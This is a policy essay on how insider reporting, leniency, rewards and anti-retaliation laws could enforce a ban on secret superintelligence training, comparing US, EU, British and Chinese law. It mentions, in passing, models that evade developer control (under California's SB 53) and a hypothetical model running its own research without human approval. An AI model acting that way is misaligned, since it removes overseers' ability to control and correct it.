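The US Justice Department introduced a leniency policy for cartels in 1978, but officials kept wide discretion over who would benefit, and very few companies applied. In 1993 the department made immunity automatic for the first cartel member to come forward before an investigation began. It also allowed leniency after that point if prosecutors did not yet have enough evidence to convict. Applications rose more than tenfold, according to *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, a survey by the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo. Spagnolo helped develop the theory of leniency and warns that the survey reflects his own strong views. A separate policy of 1994 lets an individual employee apply without the company. *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that the first person or company to report may avoid both conviction and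 penalties.

Cartels are vulnerable to such offers because their members cannot ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement. They have to trust and watch one another, so each collects evidence against the rest. People on a secret AI project also learn a lot about each other's conduct. Unlike cartel members, however, they have a common employer, who can pay for their loyalty through ordinary salaries and shares.

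The economists Massimo Motta and Michele Polo published an early dynamic model of leniency in 2003. It deals mainly with companies that authorities are already investigating. Leniency encourages cartels by lowering the expected penalty, but it also lets authorities win cases with fewer resources, which frees investigators to look for more cartels. In the model, the second effect tends to be larger. Motta and Polo assumed, however, that a company that broke with its cartel could no longer be convicted or inform on its former partners, so no company had a reason to confess before an investigation started.

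Spagnolo removed the assumption and reached quite different conclusions. If a company that quits a cartel remains liable, immunity makes quitting and reporting more attractive than just quitting. Every member then has to worry that another will report first. The worry is greatest when only the first to report receives immunity, because the second may go to prison.

The engineer's example shows how such distrust builds. Suppose investigators have a 10 per cent chance of catching her unaided, and each of her colleagues has an independent 6 per cent chance of reporting. With five colleagues, her chance of punishment is 34 per cent, just below the threshold for reporting under immunity. A sixth colleague raises it to 38 per cent, and she should now report before one of them does. The effect would be weaker if the colleagues were all loyal to the same founder.

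Rewards can strengthen the race further. In Spagnolo's model, paying the first reporter out of the other members' fines could deter every cartel without any inspections, provided the fines are large enough. In Becker's model, by contrast, a penalty has no effect on someone certain to escape detection. The reward has to be smaller than the total fines on the others, because otherwise a group could take turns reporting and share the profit.

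Leniency can also help criminals control each other. Paolo Buccirossi and Spagnolo modelled illegal exchanges such as bribery, in which one party performs first and has to trust the other to follow. A modest reduction in penalty makes the first party's threat to report the second credible. The leader of an AI project could use the same threat against a wavering engineer if the law let leaders confess and go free. The American leniency policy of 1993 excluded companies that had coerced others or clearly led the cartel. Rewards also weaken the threat, because someone who could earn money by reporting cannot credibly promise to stay silent.

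### Evidence from real and laboratory cartels

Economists cannot count undiscovered cartels, so a rise in confessions might mean better detection or simply more cartels. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) addresses this problem by modelling how discoveries should change after leniency is introduced. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump at first. If it also deters cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller found this pattern in the complete set of American cartel charges over 20 years. His estimates imply that the 1993 leniency reform raised the detection rate by about 62 per cent and cut the rate at which cartels formed by about 59 per cent.

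Those figures are reliable only if the model is right and nothing else changed cartel behaviour at the same time. The economist Steffen Brenner found no comparable deterrent effect from the European Union's first programme, which began in 1996 and was less generous. Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80 to 90 per cent of American leniency applications arrived after the Justice Department had opened an investigation. Such late reporting matters more for a forbidden training run than for price-fixing, where a court can still fine the members.

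In laboratory experiments, researchers can see every cartel agreement, including those that enforcement misses. In Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues' *Trust and Deterrence*, participants played rival firms that could form cartels. The experimenters compared ordinary enforcement with immunity for the first to report, and varied the fine and the chance of detection. The size of the fine mattered most for deterrence when immunity was available, while the chance of detection and the expected fine mattered most when it was not. With immunity, a high fine had a strong deterrent effect even when there was no chance of outside detection, apparently because participants feared that their partners would report them.

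This finding qualifies the earlier conclusion that severity deters less than certainty, because severe penalties may work better when an accomplice can escape them by confessing. But students who play for small sums and have no shared cause are a poor guide to how engineers facing prison would behave. Other experiments also generally find fewer cartels under leniency, although in some, the cartels that still formed charged higher prices. Similarly, an AI project that survived a leniency offer might be one whose members trusted each other unusually well.

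### When everyone is breaking the law

Insiders may also stay silent because most of their colleagues see nothing wrong with the work. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017) model laws that depend on private reports for enforcement. The 2014 working-paper version, *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, opens with the example of duelling. Louis XIII of France banned it in 1626, and he and his successor, Louis XIV, executed officers for taking part. But the authorities saw few duels themselves and relied on participants and bystanders to report them. One historian counted 10,000 duels among French officers, with over 4,000 deaths, in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign.

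In the model, each person chooses how far to take some activity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then works with a randomly chosen partner. Leaving out fines, the person's payoff is:

u = −a(B − θ)² − (1 − a)(B − B′)² − ζM

B is the person's actual behaviour, θ is the behaviour they would prefer, B′ is their partner's behaviour and M is the average behaviour of everyone else. The number a is the weight people give to their own preference rather than to fitting in with a partner, and ζ measures the harm they suffer from others' behaviour. The law sets a maximum, L. If the government detects a violation or the partner reports it, the violator pays a fine and must reduce their behaviour to L. In the basic model, only someone who obeys the law can report, because a report leads the authorities to examine both partners.

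Law-abiding people want to report, since bringing a partner down to the legal limit reduces the mismatch in their behaviour. But if most people are breaking the law, few can report, so breaking it becomes safer and more people do it. Harsher fines reduce the number of violators, but those who remain exceed the limit by more, because they choose their behaviour to match other committed violators.

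A sudden change in the law is especially likely to fail. Suppose the normal level of behaviour is 0.8. Someone who obeys a new limit of 0.7 differs from a typical partner by 0.1, while a limit of 0.3 makes the difference 0.5. Because the loss from a mismatch rises with its square, the second person loses 25 times as much by obeying. Acemoglu and Jackson prove that, when people care greatly about fitting in and public enforcement is weak, an abrupt tightening can lead everyone to break the law at first and some to keep breaking it indefinitely. Reaching the same limit in small steps can keep everyone within the law throughout.

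The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could abruptly outlaw existing work if, as its critics argue, it covers models the leading laboratories already have. Staff who might have reported a colleague would then have to worry about their own liability. An amnesty for people who stop work and disclose what they have done by a fixed date would address that worry. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, reporting rises greatly when violators can report under an amnesty. They also find that rewards can restore reporting where people would otherwise tolerate a violation.

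Gradual tightening is harder to recommend for superintelligence, because supporters of a ban doubt there is time for it. They can also argue that AI researchers have no settled norm in favour of the work, since some have publicly endorsed the Act or criticised their own employers. However, the model also finds that private reporting weakens when violators can choose to work with other violators, as smugglers do. In later years, reporting would be weaker for the same reason in a secret laboratory that hired only people who believe in the work.

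### What rewards have achieved

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), the best-known study of the subject, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about 18 per cent of them. In healthcare, employees exposed 41 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales attribute this gap largely to financial rewards. The False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, and healthcare companies receive a great deal of public money. Healthcare may differ in other ways, such as having more employees with professional duties to patients, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that rewards explain the gap.

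In the same study, employees reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing significant responsibilities in 82 per cent of the cases in which their names became public. A reward that looks generous may therefore do little more than compensate an employee for a lost career.

*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, by Jetson Leder-Luis, examines successful whistleblower lawsuits over Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, and tracks later spending on the kinds of claim each suit challenged. He estimates that settlements worth $1.9 billion deterred nearly $19 billion of spending over the following five years. Most of the benefit therefore came from changes in what healthcare providers billed rather than from the money recovered. Because he chose major successful cases, the tenfold return is probably much higher than an average report would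 produce. Medicare also records every payment, so the effect on fraud can be measured far more clearly than the effect on secret AI research could be.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs the reward programme that lawmakers most often copy. It pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected when original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In the year to September 2025, the programme received about 27,000 tips and awarded just over $60 million to 48 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The SEC refused awards to 275 others. There was about one award for every 560 tips, but most of the awards were for tips from earlier years because cases take years.

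SEC whistleblower awards have fluctuated widely. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) compares the last four fiscal years, but covers the latest only up to August.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
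| 2026, to August | $88 million | 25 | $3.5 million |

The average award was higher in 2026 than in 2025, despite the article's title, but the typical award shrank. Three people received nearly 90 per cent of the money, and 14 received less than $500,000 each. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, calls the small awards and technical denials self-defeating because large awards attract senior executives. His organisation campaigns for such rewards, but he is right that a potential reporter will consider the chance of payment as well as its size. If an engineer thinks she has a one-in-four chance of receiving $4 million, the offer is worth at most $1 million to her, and less if she dislikes risk.

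### Paying for reports of smuggled chips

The U.S. Senate's version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would extend the SEC's approach to American export controls, including those on advanced AI chips. Someone whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects. If a court fined a smuggling ring $50 million but the government collected only $10 million, the whistleblower would get $1 million to $3 million. They would get nothing if the case ended in prison sentences without a fine.

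Whistleblowers would not have to be American citizens under the bill, which matters because much of the smuggling passes through Southeast Asia. They could report anonymously through a lawyer, but may have to reveal their identity to collect an award. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. Compliance officers and auditors, who would often be the first to notice a suspicious order, could receive awards only in certain circumstances, for example if they had told their employer at least 120 days earlier or reasonably believed that the employer was obstructing an investigation.

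The bill does not give smugglers immunity. In the engineer's terms, it raises r and, by banning retaliation, lowers c, but it does not change h. It is therefore better suited to encouraging reports from a warehouse clerk who has done nothing wrong than from a broker who forged the export papers.

*The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that the programme would probably pay for itself, citing the more than $6 billion in penalties that the SEC's programme has helped generate over a decade. The bill has bipartisan support. Representative Kean's office quotes John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, in favour of the House version.

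The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Senator Mike Rounds, *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China Unanimously Passes*). In June it was still waiting in the House (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). Its reward provision could also become law through the annual defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe that bill's main chip measures, including a requirement that businesses track their chips. They do not mention rewards, but they could easily have missed a provision in a text of more than 4,000 pages.

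### What carries over to an AI ban

Unlike chip smuggling, a secret training run may produce no sales, profits or fines. A small laboratory may have spent all its money by the time inspectors arrive, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would dissolve a guilty company, leaving its other creditors to compete for whatever remained. A reward for reporting prohibited AI development would therefore need public money, ideally a fixed sum that Congress had set aside in advance. The US State Department already pays for information about terrorism this way. Fines from large companies could help refill the fund, but the payment to the reporter should not depend on them.

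A reward would have to be large to offset what some insiders could lose by reporting. Kokotajlo's equity at OpenAI was worth nearly $2 million, and some senior staff hold much more. Under a scheme that pays 10 to 30 per cent, the government would have to collect a fine of between $6.7 million and $20 million to replace $2 million. For an engineer with $20 million in shares, the fine would have to be ten times as large. Her shares might also lose their value if somebody else exposed the company, so she has less to gain by staying silent. Still, rewards are more likely to persuade a technician or a contractor than a co-founder. An engineer in an authoritarian state might want asylum more than money.

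Rewards can also make secrecy more expensive, even if nobody claims one. Cécile Aubert, William Kovacic and Patrick Rey modelled a cartel in which employees could collect money for reporting it. The company has to make silence worth as much as the reward to everyone who knows. If 150 people could each claim $2 million, it would have to make their silence worth $300 million in total. The obvious response is to tell fewer people and avoid replacing those who know, as the economists predict for cartels. That would slow a large project but have little effect on one with five members.

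Cartel-style immunity would work better in AI law for individuals than for companies. When a cartel member confesses, the price-fixing normally stops and customers benefit. A laboratory that confessed after finishing a forbidden model might already have copied it or learned how to build another. Company-wide immunity could then act as insurance, letting a developer build the model and confess if someone inside the company seemed about to report it. An AI law could offer immunity to employees, and only reduced penalties to a company that had stopped the work and surrendered every copy.

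The promise also has to be certain. A prosecutor's decision not to charge somebody may not bind another agency or country. With the engineer's original numbers, even a 5 per cent chance of punishment after reporting raises her threshold from 35 to 40 per cent. The 1978 cartel programme suggests that an offer that depends on officials' discretion will attract few people. ControlAI's draft offers immunity, while the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an American bill, aims more narrowly to prohibit employment discrimination against people who report.

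The rule that only the first reporter benefits may be the hardest part of leniency to transfer. It encourages insiders to report before others do, but it also discourages a second witness from coming forward. In the earlier example of an inspectorate, a second independent report raised the chance of guilt from 29 to 89 per cent. A cartel authority can take months to persuade other members to plead guilty, while AI inspectors may have to act on a single report within days. One compromise would be to give the first person full immunity and the largest reward, and a smaller reduction in penalty to anyone who adds new evidence within, say, a week. This would weaken the incentive to report first, because the second person would also benefit, but that seems reasonable if a single uncorroborated report would otherwise lead to no action.

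### False reports, delay and conscience

Money might tempt people to invent violations, and the SEC does receive many worthless submissions. Two people sent about 12,000 of its 27,000 tips in 2025, and it barred five claimants that year over frivolous claims for awards. Such submissions burden its staff, but paying awards only for successful cases seems to prevent a worse problem. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that the larger rewards in healthcare had led to more frivolous lawsuits.

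The value of rewards to an AI inspectorate depends mainly on whether they increase false reports by a larger proportion than true ones. The earlier example had 8 true and about 20 false reports. If rewards doubled both, a single report would still imply a 29 per cent chance of guilt. Inspectors would have twice as much work, but would also learn of twice as many real projects. If rewards instead raised true reports to 12 and false ones to 98, the chance of guilt would fall to about 11 per cent.

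The chip bill tries to discourage fabricated reports by requiring a statement under penalty of perjury before an award is paid. It also lets the Commerce Department exclude people who repeatedly submit reports that are not credible. Perjury means knowingly lying, so an honest mistake would not count, but an engineer without a lawyer might not realise that. A better rule for AI might accept unsworn reports at first and require a sworn statement only when someone claims an award.

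Delay may be a more serious problem for AI. A reporter who will receive a share of the eventual fine may do better by letting the offence grow. The SEC therefore reduces awards when people wait unreasonably long, as it did eight times in 2025. These reductions can preserve some incentive to hurry, but the SEC makes them years later, when it decides the award. For AI, the simplest answer is to separate the reward from the size of the offence and reduce the reward over time. A reward of $2 million that lost a tenth of its value every month would be worth about $1.06 million after six months. The largest payment should go to someone who reports before the training run begins, even though there is least to punish at that point. Competition between reporters also helps, because anyone who waits may lose both the money and the immunity to a colleague.

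The chip bill's 120-day wait for compliance staff is meant to protect internal reporting, and it gives an honest company time to correct a mistake. But a secret laboratory could complete a training run in that time, so an AI law would need to let compliance staff go straight to the authorities when the danger is urgent.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) describes a laboratory test of whether paying whistleblowers displaces conscience, as some critics fear. Employees in the experiment could report lawbreaking that benefited their firm at the public's expense. Financial rewards significantly increased reporting and did not substantially weaken the motives that came from expecting other people's approval or disapproval. When other people could judge the whistleblower, employees reported more if those people understood the harm, and less if they did not. The harm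 from a secret AI project may be hard for outsiders to see, which is a reason to let people report without publicity.

The experiment cannot show how someone would behave with a career and several million dollars at stake. Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the 2024 open letter spoke out with no prospect of payment, so conscience is enough for some people. A reward would give them little extra reason to report, but it could help support them afterwards. It could also let a defence lawyer attack them at trial as paid witnesses. Prosecutors can reduce that risk by using the insider's information to find chip records and documents, so that the case does not depend on the insider's word.

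## Legal protection against retaliation

An engineer who reports a secret project may collect a reward and avoid prosecution but still lose her job. Whistleblower laws try to reduce the harm from such retaliation. They rarely prevent the dismissal, but they give her a legal claim afterwards if she made a protected disclosure, which is a report that qualifies for protection because of its content, its recipient and her reasonable belief in it.

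Five questions decide whether she has a claim and how much it is worth:

1. Whom does the law cover?
2. What may they report?
3. To whom may they report it?
4. What must they prove about the retaliation?
5. What do they receive if they win?

A claim usually fails if the answer to any of the first three questions is unfavourable. For example, a law that covers only employees does not protect a contractor who reports a real danger to the right agency.

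### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would start its pause at 10^25 operations, so a company secretly training a model with 3 × 10^25 operations could violate that Act without being a frontier developer under California law.

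SB 53 gives its main new right only to a "covered employee". FindLaw's text of the Labor Code defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a theft of model weights that causes harm and a loss of control that injures someone. The scope of this definition is still unclear. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it could include everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent theft, or only a few members of the safety team. The engineers who run the training may not be covered, even though they would be among the first to know about a prohibited training run.

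Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The third is close to what supporters of a superintelligence ban fear. But an engineer can seldom estimate how many people an uncontrolled model might kill, and the Institute for Law & AI worries that the threshold will discourage people from reporting.

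Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations in any industry. SB 53 makes that law more useful by creating new duties that a company can violate. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, any employee can now report her company for making false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. Neither law clearly covers contractors, although according to the same article, a good lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers some of them.

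SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a concern to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but it does not protect her if she goes to the press. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not see that report.

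The anonymous channel would suit a company whose leaders are honest but which has a reckless team. If the leaders had ordered the forbidden work themselves, a report would warn them that an employee was ready to talk. They might also identify her, because few people are eligible to use the channel and SB 53 does not forbid a company to look for the author of a report. The Institute for Law & AI found another problem in the wording. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause" for the belief. An employee who reported an honest but poorly supported suspicion might therefore be unprotected if her employer identified her.

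SB 53's rules on proof are more favourable to employees. Employers usually give another reason for a dismissal. For example, Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI said its dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026 was unrelated to concerns she had raised. Under FindLaw's text of SB 53's whistleblower section, an employee must show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Evidence making it 60 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed her for missing deadlines would meet the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, but would probably fall short of clear and convincing.

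A judge can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten the employee's colleagues into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. For an inspectorate, the order may be more useful than compensation, because an employee who keeps her job can still see what the company does.

Lawyers disagree about whether employees can recover damages for retaliation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that covered employees may claim damages for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the statute for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and predicts long, expensive lawsuits over what employees can recover. The section mentions only legal fees and court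 orders, and adds that remedies under other laws remain available. State officials can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

### How the California bill became narrower

Earlier versions of SB 53 offered broader protection. In July 2025 the bill still covered contractors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts also included board members and corporate officers. Amendments between 2 and 5 September limited the protection to employees in safety roles and shortened the list of dangers it covered. In June, an expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details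 of the late changes, and his office did not say who had asked for them.

The newspaper's account of who lost protection is persuasive, but it goes too far in describing SB 53 as a law that offers no protection before harm occurs. A covered employee can report a foreseeable catastrophe long before anyone is hurt. The statute requires past harm for most "critical safety incidents", which companies must report to the state, but not for the risks that covered employees may disclose.

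### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no whistleblower section. One proposed version would have let employees report a "substantial risk of critical harm" and would have fined companies up to $10,000 per employee for retaliation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the final version dropped this protection even though it copied much of the rest of California's SB 53.

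The omission matters less than it might seem to, because New York's general law is broader than California's special one. *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, published by the New York State Senate, covers former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff. It protects reports of either a legal violation or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. It also protects people who refuse to take part in the work. An employee who wins can recover her job, lost pay, legal fees and, if the employer acted maliciously, punitive damages.

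The main drawback is that an employee normally has to tell a supervisor before she tells the government, and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is serious and imminent, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows and will do nothing. One of these exceptions would probably cover someone who discovers a secret project, but she may have to convince a court of that later. The court can also order her to pay the employer's legal fees if her claim had no basis.

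Illinois modelled its whistleblower rules on California's. They take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the state's requirement for independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of a covered employee and the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. It leaves out California's provisions on the burden of proof, legal fees and temporary court orders.

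The Illinois Act also forbids retaliation without providing a clear way to punish it. Its list of offences that carry civil penalties does not include retaliation, and the Act creates no private right to sue. Employees will therefore have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited* shows that this law covers reports of legal violations and of substantial and specific dangers. The law excludes independent contractors, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act*. The AI Act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably correct the error, but some employees may not want to rely on that.

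| Law | Whom it covers | What they may report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees in safety roles | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Narrow coverage |
| California, general law | All employees | Any violation of law | Excludes lawful dangers |
| New York, general law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Any violation of law; substantial and specific dangers | Usually requires telling the employer first |
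| Illinois, AI Act | Employees in safety roles | Catastrophic risks; violations of the Act | No clear remedy |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | Any violation of law; substantial and specific dangers | Excludes contractors |

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and other federal bills

No federal statute specifically protects AI employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) would be the first. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats on 15 May 2025, and it went to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions, according to the U.S. Senate's record. Twenty-two organisations later wrote to that committee in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They argued that insiders' most useful warnings had often been about conduct that was dangerous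 but not yet illegal.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any business. They could report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An engineer who reported a danger would therefore have to reasonably believe both that the danger existed and that the company was mishandling it. She could tell a manager, a regulator, the police, the Attorney General or any member of Congress.

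If her employer retaliated, she would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision after 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The bill takes its burden of proof, the same two-stage test as California's, from an aviation safety statute. That statute also gives people only 90 days to file a complaint. The bill allows up to six years for a court action, but someone who relied on that period and never complained to the department might lose her claim.

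A successful claimant would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If she earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, she would lose $600,000 in pay and receive $1.2 million plus interest. The bill does not mention shares, which can be worth more than salary at an AI company. A court might treat them as part of her compensation or order another "appropriate remedy", but she could not count on it. Under the U.S. Senate's text, employers could not use a contract to make her give up these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration first.

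In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, writing that August, thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They call Grassley's bill the strongest available, mainly because it does not make employees wait until a danger is illegal or catastrophic before reporting it. But they think it misses some of the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet, and they urge Congress to close these gaps with tools it already uses in other federal whistleblower laws. Their model is finance, where Congress strengthened protection after Enron collapsed and again after the 2008 crisis, and the SEC then wrote rules against the tactics companies used to buy silence.

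Grassley's bill offers no reward, requires no anonymous channel, and does not order agencies to keep a whistleblower's name secret. If a whistleblower complained of retaliation, the Department of Labor would have to notify her employer. Financial law already offers rewards and lets people report anonymously through a lawyer, so Congress could use it as a model for both.

Other federal bills could widen what people may report by giving AI companies new legal duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators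 inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. If Congress passed any of these bills together with S. 1792, breaching it would be an "AI violation" that employees and contractors could report. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own whistleblower protections.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects more kinds of people than any of the American laws. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, directors, volunteers and people who work for suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report, which matters in AI because couples often work for the same few companies. The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. She can go straight to the authorities, and she can go public if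 they fail to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that the harm was unconnected to the report.

Since 2 August 2026, the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People can write to it in any official EU language, remain anonymous, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires anonymity only for the company's own channel.

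However, the directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, and the AI Act mostly excludes research and development before a system reaches the market. An employee who reported a secret training run might therefore have to depend on national law, which differs between member states. The directive also leaves national security to the member states.

Britain relies on a general law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added its protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. It covers "workers", including agency staff and some contractors but not the genuinely self-employed. Workers can report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, environmental damage or a cover-up, if they reasonably believe doing so is in the public interest.

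In British law, a whistleblower's protection depends unusually heavily on who receives the report. Reporting to the employer is simplest. Reporting to a "prescribed person", one of the regulators on an official list, requires a reasonable belief that the allegation is substantially true and falls within that regulator's remit. A worker who reports to anyone else, including an ordinary police force, has to meet further conditions, for instance that she reasonably feared the employer would destroy evidence. Parliament could remove much of this difficulty by adding the authority that enforces an AI ban to the list.

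A British tribunal can award unlimited compensation. Within seven days of being dismissed, a worker can also ask it to continue her employment contract until the hearing, though she must show that she is likely to win. The test for dismissal is harder to meet than California's because the report has to be the main reason for the dismissal. If the employer demotes her instead, the report need only have materially influenced the decision.

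### China's internal informants

Chinese law treats whistleblowing mainly as a source of information for the state. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a system of large rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations. Under rules from 2021, market regulators can pay up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for information about major violations, and are supposed to pay insiders more than other informants. The Criminal Procedure Law gives everyone a right and a duty to report crimes, and requires the police, prosecutors and courts to keep informants safe and protect the identity of those who ask.

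An employee who has suffered retaliation has less protection. The offence of retaliating against people who make accusations applies to state officials, not private managers. She can challenge an unlawful dismissal under ordinary labour law and ask for her job back or double severance pay. Severance is normally one month's pay for each year of service, so double severance after three years would be six months' pay, though the law caps the monthly figure for high earners. S. 1792 would give an American employee who was out of work for 18 months the equivalent of three years' pay.

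### The same evidence in four cities

Suppose a researcher on a training team finds logs showing that her employer's new model now plans and runs most of its own research without anyone approving its decisions. The company has used 3 × 10^25 operations and told no one outside the company. She is an employee, but safety is not part of her job, and she wants to tell the authorities. Her country later makes this work a crime.

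In San Francisco, she has little protection before the ban. She is probably not a covered employee, and the company is too small to be a frontier developer. California's general law forbids retaliation against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, but in most cases nobody will have broken a law. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it. After a ban, the same logs would be evidence of a violation, so the general law could protect her.

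Before a ban, a researcher in London could argue that a model endangers people's health or safety. She would have to believe on reasonable grounds that harm is likely, and in Kraus v Penson (2003) an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. Few researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent could meet that test. Under a ban, she could report a crime instead. She would be protected even if she misread the statute, as long as her belief was reasonable, because the Court of Appeal held in Babula v Waltham Forest College (2007) that a reasonable but mistaken belief in a crime is enough.

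French law protects people who report a threat to the public interest as well as those who report crimes, so a whistleblower in France can describe a dangerous AI project without identifying a violation. Anyone who obstructs her report risks up to a year in prison. A ban on such projects would make her case easier to prove but give her few new rights. If the ban came with rewards for reporting, these could conflict with French law, which defines a whistleblower as someone who reports without direct payment.

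Before a ban, an employee in Beijing has no clear right to keep her job if she reports a danger that is lawful, though a regulator might still welcome the information. After a ban, she would have a legal duty to report, and the police would have to protect her identity if she asked. Her remedy against her employer would still be small. This assumes that the government wants the ban enforced, and her position would be very different if the state ran the project.

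| City | Protection before a ban | Protection after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Weak, because the work is lawful | Strong, because any employee can report a violation |
| London | Uncertain, because she must think harm likely | Strong, if she reports to the right body |
| Paris | Fairly strong, because the law covers threats to the public interest | Slightly stronger |
| Beijing | Weak | Protection of her identity, but a small remedy for dismissal |

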